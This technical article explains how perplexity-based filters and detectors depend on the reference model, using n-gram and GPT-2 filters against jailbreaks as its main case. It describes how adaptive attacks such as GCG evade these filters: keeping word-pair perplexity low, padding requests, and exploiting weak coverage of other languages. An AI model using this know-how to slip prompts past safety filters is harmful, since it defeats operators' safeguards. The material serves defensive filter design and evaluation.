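# Choosing the reference model when measuring how natural a text looks

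## What a naturalness score measures and where the reference model enters

A naturalness score measures how probable a text is according to a language model, called the reference model. A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The reference model does not have to be the model that wrote the text or the one that will receive it, and the same text can score as natural under one reference model and very unnatural under another.

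Chatbot operators use these scores to filter incoming prompts, flagging high scores because some automated attacks append strings of near-gibberish that no ordinary user would type. Teachers and publishers use them to try to flag machine-written text, usually by looking for low scores, because such text is often more predictable than human prose. Researchers who study a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, use them to look for hidden messages carried by word choices that pass for ordinary reasoning.

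### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference gave it, in view of the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 has 10. Perplexity averages surprisal over the text and then undoes the logarithm. For a text of $N$ tokens and a reference $q$,

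$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the reference model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step.

Suppose two reference models score the same four-token string. One is a bigram model, which uses counts of word pairs to predict each token from the one before it. The other is a neural model that uses all the preceding tokens.

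| Token | Bigram probability | Surprisal (bits) | Neural probability | Surprisal (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/100 | 6.6 | 1/10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1/50 | 5.6 | 1/5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1/200 | 7.6 | 1/4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1/1000 | 10.0 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| Average surprisal | | 7.5 | | 2.2 |
| Perplexity | | about 178 | | about 4.5 |

A filter that flags anything scoring above 100 would flag the string under the bigram model but not under the neural one. The string might be a technical phrase whose word pairs are rare, but which the neural model can easily complete from the opening words.

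A bigram model gives higher perplexities to nearly everything, so a fair comparison would give it a higher threshold. Recalibrating the threshold corrects for this difference in scale, but not for differences in how the two models rank texts. Suppose both models give probability 1/20 to every token of a second invented string, so that its perplexity is 20 under either. The bigram model then ranks the first string as odder, while the neural model ranks the second as odder. No bigram threshold can flag the second string while passing the first, and no neural threshold can flag the first while passing the second.

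### Why a text scores low

Suppose a writer produces text according to a distribution $p$, and a reference $q$ scores it. The expected surprisal is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{1}{q(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{1}{p(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over texts drawn from $p$. The middle step writes $1/q(x)$ as the product of $1/p(x)$ and $p(x)/q(x)$, whose logarithms add. The term $H(p)$ is the entropy of the writer, which measures how varied the writer's choices are. The term $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal from scoring with $q$ when the text follows $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) interprets these quantities in terms of codes.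 Entropy is the number of bits an ideal code for the text would need, the left-hand side is the number that a code built on $q$ uses, and the divergence is the number wasted.

Only the divergence depends on the reference, so changing the reference does not change the writer's entropy. A low score can therefore come from a predictable writer or from a reference that matches the writer well, and the sum of entropy and divergence does not show which. For example, if a writer picks evenly between two words and the reference gives each a probability of 1/8, the entropy is 1 bit and the divergence is 2 bits, so the expected surprisal is 3 bits. If a second writer picks evenly among eight words and the reference matches exactly, the expected surprisal is also 3 bits, all of it entropy, although this writer is far less predictable than the first.

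When the reference is also the model that wrote the text, the divergence is zero and the score is the writer's entropy. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of this for single texts, which is more useful than a result about averages. As a generated text gets longer, the logarithm of its perplexity under the model that generated it converges to the average entropy of that model's next-token distributions along the text. The proof does not require the text's statistics to be stable throughout. For the simpler case of tokens drawn independently, they also show that a long text from model A will typically have a lower perplexity under A than under any different model B.

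A low score under a suspected model doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because another writer's text can score lower than the model's own. The last result holds one text fixed and varies the reference, but a detector compares many texts under one reference, so differences in the writers' entropies also affect the scores. In another invented case, a reference gives one word probability 1/2 and eight others 1/16 each. Text sampled from that reference has an expected surprisal of 2.5 bits per token. A different writer who always uses the top word scores only 1 bit per token, even though the reference fits that writer imperfectly.

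Real chatbots lean in that direction. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy rate, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step. Alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into a cooperative assistant, cut this number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The largest drop at the start of a response was from 12 to 1.2. The overall reduction lowers the entropy term by about 1 to 2.3 bits per token, separate from any effect of the reference model's fit.

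For n-gram references, which predict from counts of short token sequences, the split also holds exactly for one fixed text. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) derives it, with the entropy taken from the text's own counts. That entropy term matters only for very short contexts, because a context of twenty tokens will usually occur once in a text, followed by one token, which leaves no variation to count. The formula therefore can't show whether a single neural score for a single document reflects a predictable writer or a close match to the reference model. Telling the two apart requires knowing more about the writer or taking another measurement.

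### Tokenizers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. Their perplexities therefore can't be compared directly, because perplexity depends on an average over tokens, and the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two reference models give a 20-byte sentence the same total probability, $2^{-24}$, but one tokenizer cuts it into four tokens and the other into eight. The first model averages 6 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 64, and the second averages 3 bits, which is a perplexity of 8.

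*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text from many sources, notes that models with larger vocabularies tend to have higher perplexities per token. Where researchers can, it advises them to impose one vocabulary on all the models in a comparison. Where they cannot, it falls back on bits per byte, which divides the total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 \mathrm{PPL}.$$

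Both references in the example then get 24/20 = 1.2. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two related measures, perplexity per byte and perplexity per word, which use the same total with a different divisor. Converting perplexity per token to bits per byte requires only the token count. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), 1,732 tokens cover 8,192 bytes, or about 4.73 bytes per token, so a perplexity of 16 would be about 0.85 bits per byte.

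Bits per byte removes the arbitrary divisor. It does not remove every effect of the tokenizer, despite many papers that describe it as tokenizer-independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Their bits per byte still varied with vocabulary size, and on English web text the figure was lowest near 24,000 tokens. The reason is that a tokenizer built from data makes single tokens out of common strings, so even a uniform model over those tokens favours common text. They also looked at trained models that differed in their tokenizers. Across four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and task score ran from +0.02 to −0.30. (A lower figure is supposed to be better, so a strong relationship would sit near −1.)

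Bits per byte gives the same score under any two references that assign every text the same probability, which is the important property for scoring naturalness. It does not provide a common threshold, because references may still differ in training data and architecture. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares perplexities from several models to find invented facts in answers, handles this by rescaling each model's values so that the tokens of the user's question have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This assumes that the question contains nothing suspicious. A filter can similarly judge a score by where it falls among the same reference's scores for text known to be innocent.

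### Length and windows

Perplexity depends on the average number of bits per token, so a short run of unlikely tokens raises it less in a longer text. Suppose an attack appends 20 odd tokens, at 12 bits each, to ordinary text at 4 bits per token. If the ordinary text is a 20-token request, the whole prompt averages 8 bits per token, a perplexity of 256. With 180 ordinary tokens, the average is 4.8 bits, a perplexity of 28. If the attacker instead puts a 1,980-token document before the odd tokens, the perplexity is about 17, compared with 16 for the document alone.

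Windowed perplexity is the usual remedy. The filter splits the prompt into short windows, computes the perplexity of each and keeps the highest value. With ten-token windows, the attack above scores 4,096 however long the document is, because 20 consecutive odd tokens always fill at least one window. A five-token attack can fill only half a window, so it scores at most 256.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters against attackers who knew about the filter and searched for strings that both broke the model's refusals and kept perplexity low. These strings almost always got past a filter on the whole prompt. A filter on ten-token windows let through 17% of 20-token strings, 32% of 10-token strings and 27% of 5-token strings. The catch rate therefore depends on both the window and the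 string the attacker chooses.

Windows can make a long innocent prompt look unnatural, because it contains many of them and one unusual name or line of code is enough to produce a high maximum. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, object that an isolated spike does not show that an attack string has begun. Their detector tracks the entropy of the model's predictions from token to token and accumulates evidence only while the entropy keeps drifting upward, so the effect of a single spike fades. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* labels individual tokens instead of using an average, and takes their neighbours into account.

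"Window" has another meaning in this literature. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), a sliding window is the amount of preceding text that the model may read when it predicts each token. Changing that amount changes the surprisals themselves, while changing a filter's window only changes how the filter groups them. The term "sliding window perplexity" may refer to either kind of window.

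Very short texts have the opposite problem, often scoring high for harmless reasons. The first few tokens are hard to predict because they have little context, which is why *Ask a Local* leaves up to five opening tokens out of its calibration. An average over few tokens is also noisy. In the analysis by Mudireddy and colleagues, the typical gap between a generated text's log-perplexity and its entropy shrinks roughly with the square root of length, so a text four times as long has about half the noise.

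*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the reference model. Nearly 90% of its machine-generated attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some regular prompts, many of them very short, exceeded the attacks by an order of magnitude. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English also raised perplexity. A classifier that used token count alongside perplexity raised the paper's accuracy measure, which penalises missed attacks more than false alarms, from 87.2% to 94.2%. It still missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which read like normal prose and had similar perplexity.

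### Thresholds and error rates

Any filter needs a threshold, and any threshold produces errors. A false positive is an innocent text that the filter or detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent texts flagged. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter on its own. They tested five models, each serving as the reference for its own prompts (the "self-perplexity" arrangement). On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed version flagged 8.9%. The rates varied widely by model. With the same instructions and the same rule for setting the threshold, the whole-prompt filter flagged 2.7% of instructions under Falcon and 11.1% under Vicuna.

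Detectors of machine-written text are also sensitive to the choice of reference model. When *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which scores a text's perplexity under shuffling, replaced GPT-Neo with the smaller GPT-2, the false positive rate rose by 0.061, or about six more wrongly flagged texts per hundred human-written ones.

To compare references without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so average surprisal and perplexity have the same AUC, and a reference isn't penalized for scoring every text uniformly higher. This makes it convenient for comparing references whose scores are on different scales. However, it also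 averages over thresholds nobody would use in practice.

A false positive rate does more harm when attacks are rarer, and 1% is high for a busy service. Suppose 100 prompts in 100,000 are attacks, and a filter catches 90 of them at a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags 999 innocent prompts, so about one flag in twelve is right.

Papers define "true positive rate" in incompatible ways, so readers also have to check which definition each one uses. Alon and Kamfonas treat attacks as the positive class, so a true positive is an attack that the detector caught. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024), whose filter counts word pairs, treats natural text as the positive class. Its true positive rate of 99.9% is the share of natural text that passes the filter. That equals a false positive rate of 0.1% under Alon and Kamfonas's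 definition, and neither figure measures how many attacks the filter stops.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report on instructions hidden in emails and other retrieved content, uses "true positive rate" even more narrowly, counting only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It uses "attack detection rate" for the share of all attacks caught. When Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed the exchange for signs of an attack, the detection rate against one kind of attack was 65.1%, while the true positive rate was 96%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the perplexity filter's detection rate was 75% against attacks made of random-looking tokens and zero against Actor Critic, a method that writes its attacks in natural language.

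## Counting word pairs: the n-gram reference

The simplest reference model is a table of counts. To build one, a researcher counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a large collection of text, then divides by how often the first token occurs. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example of 9,332 queries to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. A trigram model does the same with sequences of three words, and an n-gram model with sequences of n.

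*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (ICML 2025) is the fullest attempt to judge prompts this way. Boreiko and colleagues wanted to compare jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Existing attacks varied widely in fluency and in the computation they required, so comparing success rates alone treated a string of gibberish the same as a plausible paragraph. The researchers therefore defined a threat model, a statement of what an attacker is allowed to do. Under theirs, a jailbreak counts only if its text is reasonably likely to occur in ordinary writing, according to pair counts. The same rule can serve as a filter on a live system, but its main purpose is to make attacks comparable.

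### From counts to a threshold

The counts come from 1 trillion tokens of Dolma, an open and mostly English corpus of web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers and books. Raw counts have an obvious problem. A pair that never occurs in the corpus has probability zero and infinite surprisal, so a single new pair would make any prompt infinitely unnatural. Boreiko and colleagues avoid this with add-one smoothing, which treats every possible pair as if it had occurred once more than it did:

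$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(ab) + 1}{C(a) + V}.$$

Here $C(ab)$ is the number of times token $b$ follows token $a$, $C(a)$ is the number of times $a$ occurs, and $V$ is the vocabulary size.

Add-one smoothing distorts the probabilities of word pairs more when the corpus is small relative to the vocabulary. Singh (2024) objects in *N-Grams and Language Models* that it takes too much probability away from the pairs that occurred, because so many pairs did not. In the restaurant queries, which have a vocabulary of 1,446 words, "food" follows "chinese" in 82 of 158 cases, and smoothing lowers its probability from 0.52 to 83/1,604, or 0.05. With Meta's Llama 2 vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smoothing raises the denominator by only about 3% for a token that occurs a million times. In a trillion tokens, only pairs that start with a rare token are distorted as much as "chinese food".

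Kneser–Ney smoothing, a more refined method, bases a word's probability in a new setting on the number of different words it has followed, instead of on its raw frequency. "Francisco" is fairly common, for example, but it nearly always follows "San", so it should get little probability after any other word. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a comparison from 2001, reports that an interpolated version of this method, or minor variations on it, outperformed every other smoothing technique. That result concerns prediction, whereas a filter has to sort texts into two groups. Results for sorting texts by language are mixed. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) describes one set of evaluations in which adding 0.1 to every count beat Kneser–Ney, and another in which Kneser–Ney beat additive smoothing. With pair counts as plentiful as Dolma's, the choice of method probably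 matters little.

The score is a windowed perplexity with windows of eight tokens. A prompt passes if no window exceeds 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text through. This limit is extremely lenient, since it corresponds to an average of 15.2 bits per token, while guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives 15.0. With a vocabulary of that size, the filter blocks a prompt only if the pair counts predict some window slightly worse than uniform guessing would.

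Text can score worse than blind guessing because of how the smoothing formula treats common tokens. If a token occurs a billion times and some other token never follows it, that missing pair gets a probability of about one in a billion, or 30 bits. Suppose the remaining tokens in a window contribute 8 bits each. Two such missing pairs bring the average to 13.5 bits, a perplexity of about 11,600, and the window passes. Three bring it to 16.25 bits, a perplexity of about 78,000, and the filter blocks the prompt. In practice, the filter blocks clusters of near-impossible pairs but passes an isolated one, which gives some protection against the false alarms that a single odd name can cause in a windowed score.

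### Why longer sequences did worse

Boreiko and colleagues also tried sequences of up to six tokens, but pairs separated natural text from attacks better. Longer sequences did worse because their counts are too sparse, even though the extra context should make the next token easier to predict.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 1 billion different pairs, so a trillion-token corpus has roughly a thousand tokens for each possible pair. If a pair is missing from a corpus of that size, its absence is evidence that the pair is unusual. The same vocabulary allows about $10^{27}$ sequences of six tokens. A trillion-token corpus can contain at most one in a quadrillion of them, and an ordinary new sentence will often contain six-token sequences that nobody has written before.

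Smoothing then flattens whatever information is left. The following invented counts use the same formula and a vocabulary of 32,000:

| Sequence | Times the context occurs | Times the next token follows | Surprisal (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair, ordinary | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 6.7 |
| Pair, never seen | 1,000,000 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Six tokens, ordinary | 3 | 2 | 13.4 |
| Six tokens, never seen | 3 | 0 | 15.0 |

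For pairs, the ordinary continuation and the unseen one are 13.3 bits apart. For six-token sequences, they are only 1.6 bits apart, even though the ordinary continuation occurred in two cases out of three. Natural text and gibberish both score near 15 bits, so no threshold separates them well.

The usual way to handle sparse counts is backoff, which shortens the context when the corpus has too few examples of the long one. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) applied backoff to much longer contexts than earlier work. Their model starts from the whole preceding text, drops tokens from the front until what remains occurs somewhere in the corpus, and then looks up which tokens followed it there. Storing a table for every length would be impossible (a five-token table for a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would fill 28 terabytes), so they sort all the positions in the corpus alphabetically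 by the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of a given string next to each other, so they can be counted by finding the first and the last. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used a different index to do this kind of exact search at internet scale.

The longer contexts were very informative. Liu and colleagues tested the model on human-written documents kept out of its 360-billion-token corpus. It gave the true next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, against 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. The median sequence it used, counting the predicted token, was seven tokens long. When it could use sequences of sixteen or more tokens, it was right over 75% of the time.

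Longer contexts improve prediction a great deal, but this doesn't show that Boreiko and colleagues stopped too early, because infini-gram gives no usable perplexity of its own. For more than half of the tokens, the corpus contained exactly one continuation, and the model gave it probability 1. That continuation was correct in 75% of those cases. In the other 25%, which make up about one token in eight of the whole text, the token a human actually wrote had probability zero. A single such token makes the perplexity infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore took a weighted average of the count-based probability and a neural model's probability for each token, so that tokens with a count-based probability of zero still get some probability from the neural model. The mixture had up to 73% lower perplexity than the neural model alone. It looks promising as a reference for naturalness because the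 two parts fail on different tokens. Among tokens to which Llama 2 gave very low probability, the counts still favoured the right one more than 20% of the time, and about half the time where the corpus had a single continuation. A mixed reference could therefore pass some innocent text that a neural filter would flag, but it would need a neural network, which the pair table was meant to avoid.

Another risk of building a filter on long contexts is that any string in the corpus would look natural, including a published attack string that someone had posted on a web page. Liu and colleagues faced the same problem and had to remove documents from their corpus that overlapped heavily with the test texts, since the model could otherwise have scored well by copying. Pair counts are much less affected, because under add-one smoothing a single appearance lowers the surprisal of a previously unseen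 pair by only one bit.

### What a fixed table offers

Boreiko and colleagues give three reasons for preferring counts to a neural reference. The most important is that a fixed table gives a prompt the same score whichever model receives it. Under self-perplexity, the reference changes with the target, and Jain and colleagues' filters flagged very different shares of the same instructions depending on the model. If attacks succeed less often against model A than against model B under self-perplexity filters, A may be harder to break, or it may just assign the attack text a lower probability. A fixed table removes the second possibility. It also needs no recalibration when a new target model comes out.

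The table also needs little memory or compute. At eight bytes per entry, all the possible pairs from a 32,000-token vocabulary would fit in about 8 gigabytes, and scoring a prompt takes one lookup per token. Software developers have adopted even smaller versions. ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026) describes a filter for an open-source agent program that sorts characters into classes and computes a bigram perplexity over the classes at the end of each incoming message. It also checks the share of punctuation and looks for tokens that mix letters, digits and symbols. The filter runs without calling another model and is off by default. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses no pair table and instead counts characters per token. This works because tokenizers store common strings as single long tokens, so disguised or garbled text tends to break up into short ones.

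The last advantage is that a user can trace each score to its causes. The score is an average over pairs, each pair has a count, and each count is a sum over the datasets that make up Dolma. Suppose the filter blocks a prompt, and the pair with the highest surprisal in the window that triggered the block is a closing bracket followed by a surname. The table might show that this pair occurs 400 times in the corpus and that 390 of those are in code. The operator then knows what triggered the block and what kind of writing usually contains that pair. A neural model also gives a surprisal for each token, but that number doesn't identify the documents behind it.

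When Boreiko and colleagues applied this to successful attacks, they found that the attacks relied on infrequent pairs. Some of these pairs were absent from real-world text, while others were rare and specific to particular sources, such as Reddit or the code datasets. So some of these pairs got past the filter because programmers or Reddit users write them. The choice of corpus therefore affects what the filter blocks. A bank could leave code out of the counts for its customer-service chatbot so that code-specific pairs count as unseen, but it would then block more customers who paste in an error message. Jurafsky and Martin similarly advise taking test data from the kind of language the model will face, such as chemistry lectures for a system that transcribes them.

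*Counting Clues* (2025) used infini-gram to count how often the names of diagnoses occur in web text, and found that a leading space or a capital letter changes the tokens and therefore the count. The study therefore searched for several spellings of each name and combined the counts. A word pair that looks absent from Dolma may be absent only in that spelling, and a prompt may score as odd only because it is typed in capitals.

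Much of the recent work with n-gram indexes traces where text came from rather than measuring how natural it looks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a text came from a Pythia model by matching stretches of up to eight tokens against an index of the data the Pythia models were trained on at each step. A long match is evidence of a text's origin but poor evidence of its naturalness, since an ordinary passage can match nothing for more than a few words.

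### What pair counts leave out

A bigram model uses one token of context, so it cannot measure whether a whole sentence is coherent. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A reader expects "England" or "the UK" to follow, but a trigram model uses only "city in" and a bigram model only "in", so any country fits about equally well. A bigram model also misses grammatical agreement between distant words. In "the keys to the cabinet in the hall is missing", every neighbouring pair is common, so the mismatch between "keys" and "is" does not lower the score.

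Nonsense can score well under an n-gram model. Jurafsky and Martin print a sentence generated at random from a trigram model of Jane Austen's writing, in which some people "perceived a chaise and four to wish for". Each word is plausible given the two before it, so the model would give the sentence a normal score for Austen.

The greater limitation for a filter is that word-pair counts don't measure intent. A harmful request in plain English passes because its word pairs are common. Neural references don't solve this either. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 fluent prompts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks.

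### Attacks with and without knowledge of the filter

The bigram filter was almost completely effective against attacks that weren't designed to get past it. The strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison had an average success rate of 0.89 across the target models without the filter and 0.00 with it. GCG, an automated attack that appends near-gibberish to a request, had an average success rate of 0.009 with the filter. The paper prints this average as 0.09, but 0.009 is the mean of its individual entries.

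These numbers are weak evidence of how the filter would perform once attackers knew about it, so Boreiko and colleagues adapted the popular attacks to keep their text within the limit and compared them again. Success rates against modern safety-tuned models were lower than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search directly over tokens did significantly better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. This ranking was less expected, since prompts written by a language model are fluent from the start. But the filter only requires that word pairs not be too improbable, and the search methods were able to meet that requirement and still break the target. The drop to 0.00 therefore reflected the particular strings tested, and the methods that produced them recovered much of their strength once adapted.

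A smaller experiment compared the bigram filter with self-perplexity on 50 harmful requests, using an attack adapted to each filter. The attack succeeded on 90% of the requests without a filter and on 62% with either the bigram filter or self-perplexity, whether self-perplexity was measured over windows or the whole prompt. The filters differed in how much compute the attacker needed, which self-perplexity raised about 4.5-fold.

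The three identical figures are weaker evidence than they look. A rate of 0.62 on 50 requests means 31 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.48 to 0.74. Two filters whose true rates differ by ten percentage points could still tie in a sample of this size. Boreiko and colleagues also transferred the whole-prompt figure from the windowed filter instead of running a separate attack, so an attack aimed only at the whole-prompt score might succeed more often. But the drop from 45 successes to 31 is too large to put down to chance.

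Boreiko and colleagues conclude that self-perplexity gives a false sense of security, because it makes attacks require more computation without making them fail more often than the bigram filter does. This conclusion can reasonably be disputed, since much of computer security works by making attacks more laborious. For example, websites store passwords with deliberately slow functions so that a thief who steals the database can try fewer guesses per second. This is considered real security even though a patient thief would eventually succeed. A self-perplexity filter also adds little computation for the defender, since the target model has to process the prompt anyway, and a measure that adds much more work for the attacker than for the defender is normally worth having.

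How far that reply holds depends on the size of the increase. A factor of 4.5 is equivalent to adding about two bits to a secret key, which cryptographers would not regard as protection. It would hold back someone producing attacks in bulk on a fixed compute budget, who could produce fewer than a quarter as many. It would barely affect someone who needs a single success, and if a successful string can be shared, later attackers don't need to repeat the search. The charge of false security is therefore right about one mistake. A tester who gives every attack the same compute budget may see a lower success rate under self-perplexity and conclude that the target is more robust, when the attack has only run out of compute. The charge goes too far as a general verdict on defences that increase the compute an attack needs, and it does not apply to the 14 of 50 requests that stopped succeeding under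 the filters even after the attack had adapted.

### The same text under two references

A text adapted to look natural under one reference model may not look natural under another. Boreiko and colleagues found that the perplexity of their adapted attack text fell about 334-fold under the bigram model but about 14-fold under Llama 2.

Perplexity fell 334-fold under the bigram table, which is 8.4 bits per token, and 14-fold, or 3.8 bits, under a reference that the attack had not been adapted to. A little under half of the improvement in bits therefore carried over to the second reference. The text became more natural in a sense that both models share, but the rest of the gain was specific to pair counts. Someone who judged the adapted text only by the bigram table would greatly overestimate how ordinary it had become.

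Jurafsky and Martin warn against testing a model repeatedly on the same test set, because the developer ends up tuning the model to that set's peculiarities. Similarly, an attack that has to satisfy a particular reference model exploits that model's peculiarities. A claim that adapted text looks natural is much more convincing if the score comes from a model that was not used in the adaptation.

Neural and n-gram references agree quite well on ordinary text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the word probabilities of more than 1,400 saved versions of neural models with n-gram counts from the same training data. Early in training, the neural probabilities followed the frequencies of single words most closely. They then moved towards pair counts, and later towards longer sequences,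 up to five words, the longest the study measured. Three simple quantities (a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words) explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

A bigram table thus resembles a neural model early in its training. Michaelov and colleagues also found that larger models end up further from the short-sequence counts than smaller ones do, so a gap like the one between 334 and 14 may well be wider with a larger neural reference. However, they tested only natural sentences, and strings that an attacker has optimised could behave differently.

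### Requests in other languages

The threshold is supposed to pass 99.9% of natural text. Boreiko and colleagues checked this on requests translated into other languages, and the share that the filter rejected varied enormously:

| Language | Requests rejected |
| --- | --- |
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |

The paper describes these rates as low, which is fair for English, even though 0.3% is three times the nominal rate. That description is hard to defend for German, where the filter would reject more than a quarter of chatbot requests, or for Finnish, where it would reject two out of three. Detectors of machine-written text show a related bias against people who write English as a second language.

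The German and Finnish figures are probably due to the corpus. Dolma is mostly English, so many pairs that are routine in German are rare or missing in the table. Finnish forms long words by adding many endings, and a tokenizer designed mainly for English cuts them into fragments that seldom occur together in English text. The requests are natural, but the reference model was built from very little text like them.

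The rejection rate of 0.0% for Chinese may mean that the filter does nothing in that language. Many tokenizers have no token for most Chinese characters and represent each one by its three bytes. The second and third bytes can each take only 64 values, so even if all values were equally likely, each of these bytes would score about 6 bits, far below the limit of 15.2. If that happened here, a random jumble of Chinese characters would pass as easily as a polite question. Scoring shuffled Chinese sentences would show whether the filter can reject unnatural Chinese text.

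A separate limit for each language would reduce the German and Finnish rejections, if the operator had innocent text in those languages to calibrate on. But the Finnish limit would have to be much higher than 38,276, so attack strings that the English limit blocks could pass if the filter misclassified them as Finnish. It would be better to count pairs in a corpus with enough German and Finnish text, which would lower the scores of innocent requests without raising the limit for everything else.

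## Scoring prompts with a neural model: a small outside model or the target itself

A neural reference model scores each token using all the text before it, so it can detect problems that pair counts miss, such as a sentence that changes subject halfway through. To filter prompts this way, an operator can use a small fixed model, usually GPT-2, that has no other role in the system, or have the target model (the one the filter protects) score its own input. *LatentBreak* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks, lists the choice of scoring model among the core components of a perplexity detector and notes that models differ in how well they detect attack text.

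### A small outside model

With an outside reference, the filter splits the prompt into tokens with the reference model's tokenizer, computes the perplexity and compares it with a threshold. The prompt reaches the target only if its perplexity is below the threshold. Alon and Kamfonas tested this design in 2023 with GPT-2 as the reference. They ran GCG against Vicuna, an open chatbot model, to produce 1,407 attack prompts, and compared these with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections of questions, instructions, conversations and code. The best single threshold was a perplexity of 997.

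Their classifier uses both length and perplexity. It combines many decision trees, so it can learn that a perplexity of 1,500 is suspicious in a 50-token prompt but common in a 3-token one. It caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set, probably partly because the attack's default settings attach a suffix of roughly fixed length to a short request. An attacker who padded the request with ordinary text would produce a prompt with a different combination of length and perplexity, one for which the training data contained no GCG attacks.

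Some of the generated prompts still had GCG's starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks, and their perplexity was below 18. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and after a few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict, even though hardly anyone would type such a prompt. Alon and Kamfonas reasonably set these prompts aside because the starting suffix does not break the target, but these examples still show that very unnatural text can have low perplexity.

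Short messages cause the opposite error. One-word messages such as "yes" and "Continue" had no perplexity, because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. In a slightly longer message, a single typo can trigger the filter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", which has a GPT-2 perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "goodd" raises it to 1,045, just above the best threshold in the GCG experiment. Changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237.

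NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents two filters of this type in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safety checks to chatbots. Both use GPT-2 Large. For prompts of more than 20 words, the prefix and suffix filter computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and blocks the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts, so the reported detection of 49 out of 50 follows from that choice and does not predict performance on new attacks. The false positive rate, 0.04% on a collection of harmless prompts, is more informative.

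The other filter divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the ratio exceeds 89.79. Higher perplexity lowers the ratio, so the filter blocks long, predictable prompts and lets gibberish through. A role-play prompt with length 3,000 and perplexity 20 has a ratio of 150, so the filter blocks it. A GCG prompt with length 200 and perplexity 2,000 has a ratio of 0.1 and passes. The rule makes sense for human-written jailbreaks, which often run to several fluent paragraphs and which the GPT-2 classifier missed completely.

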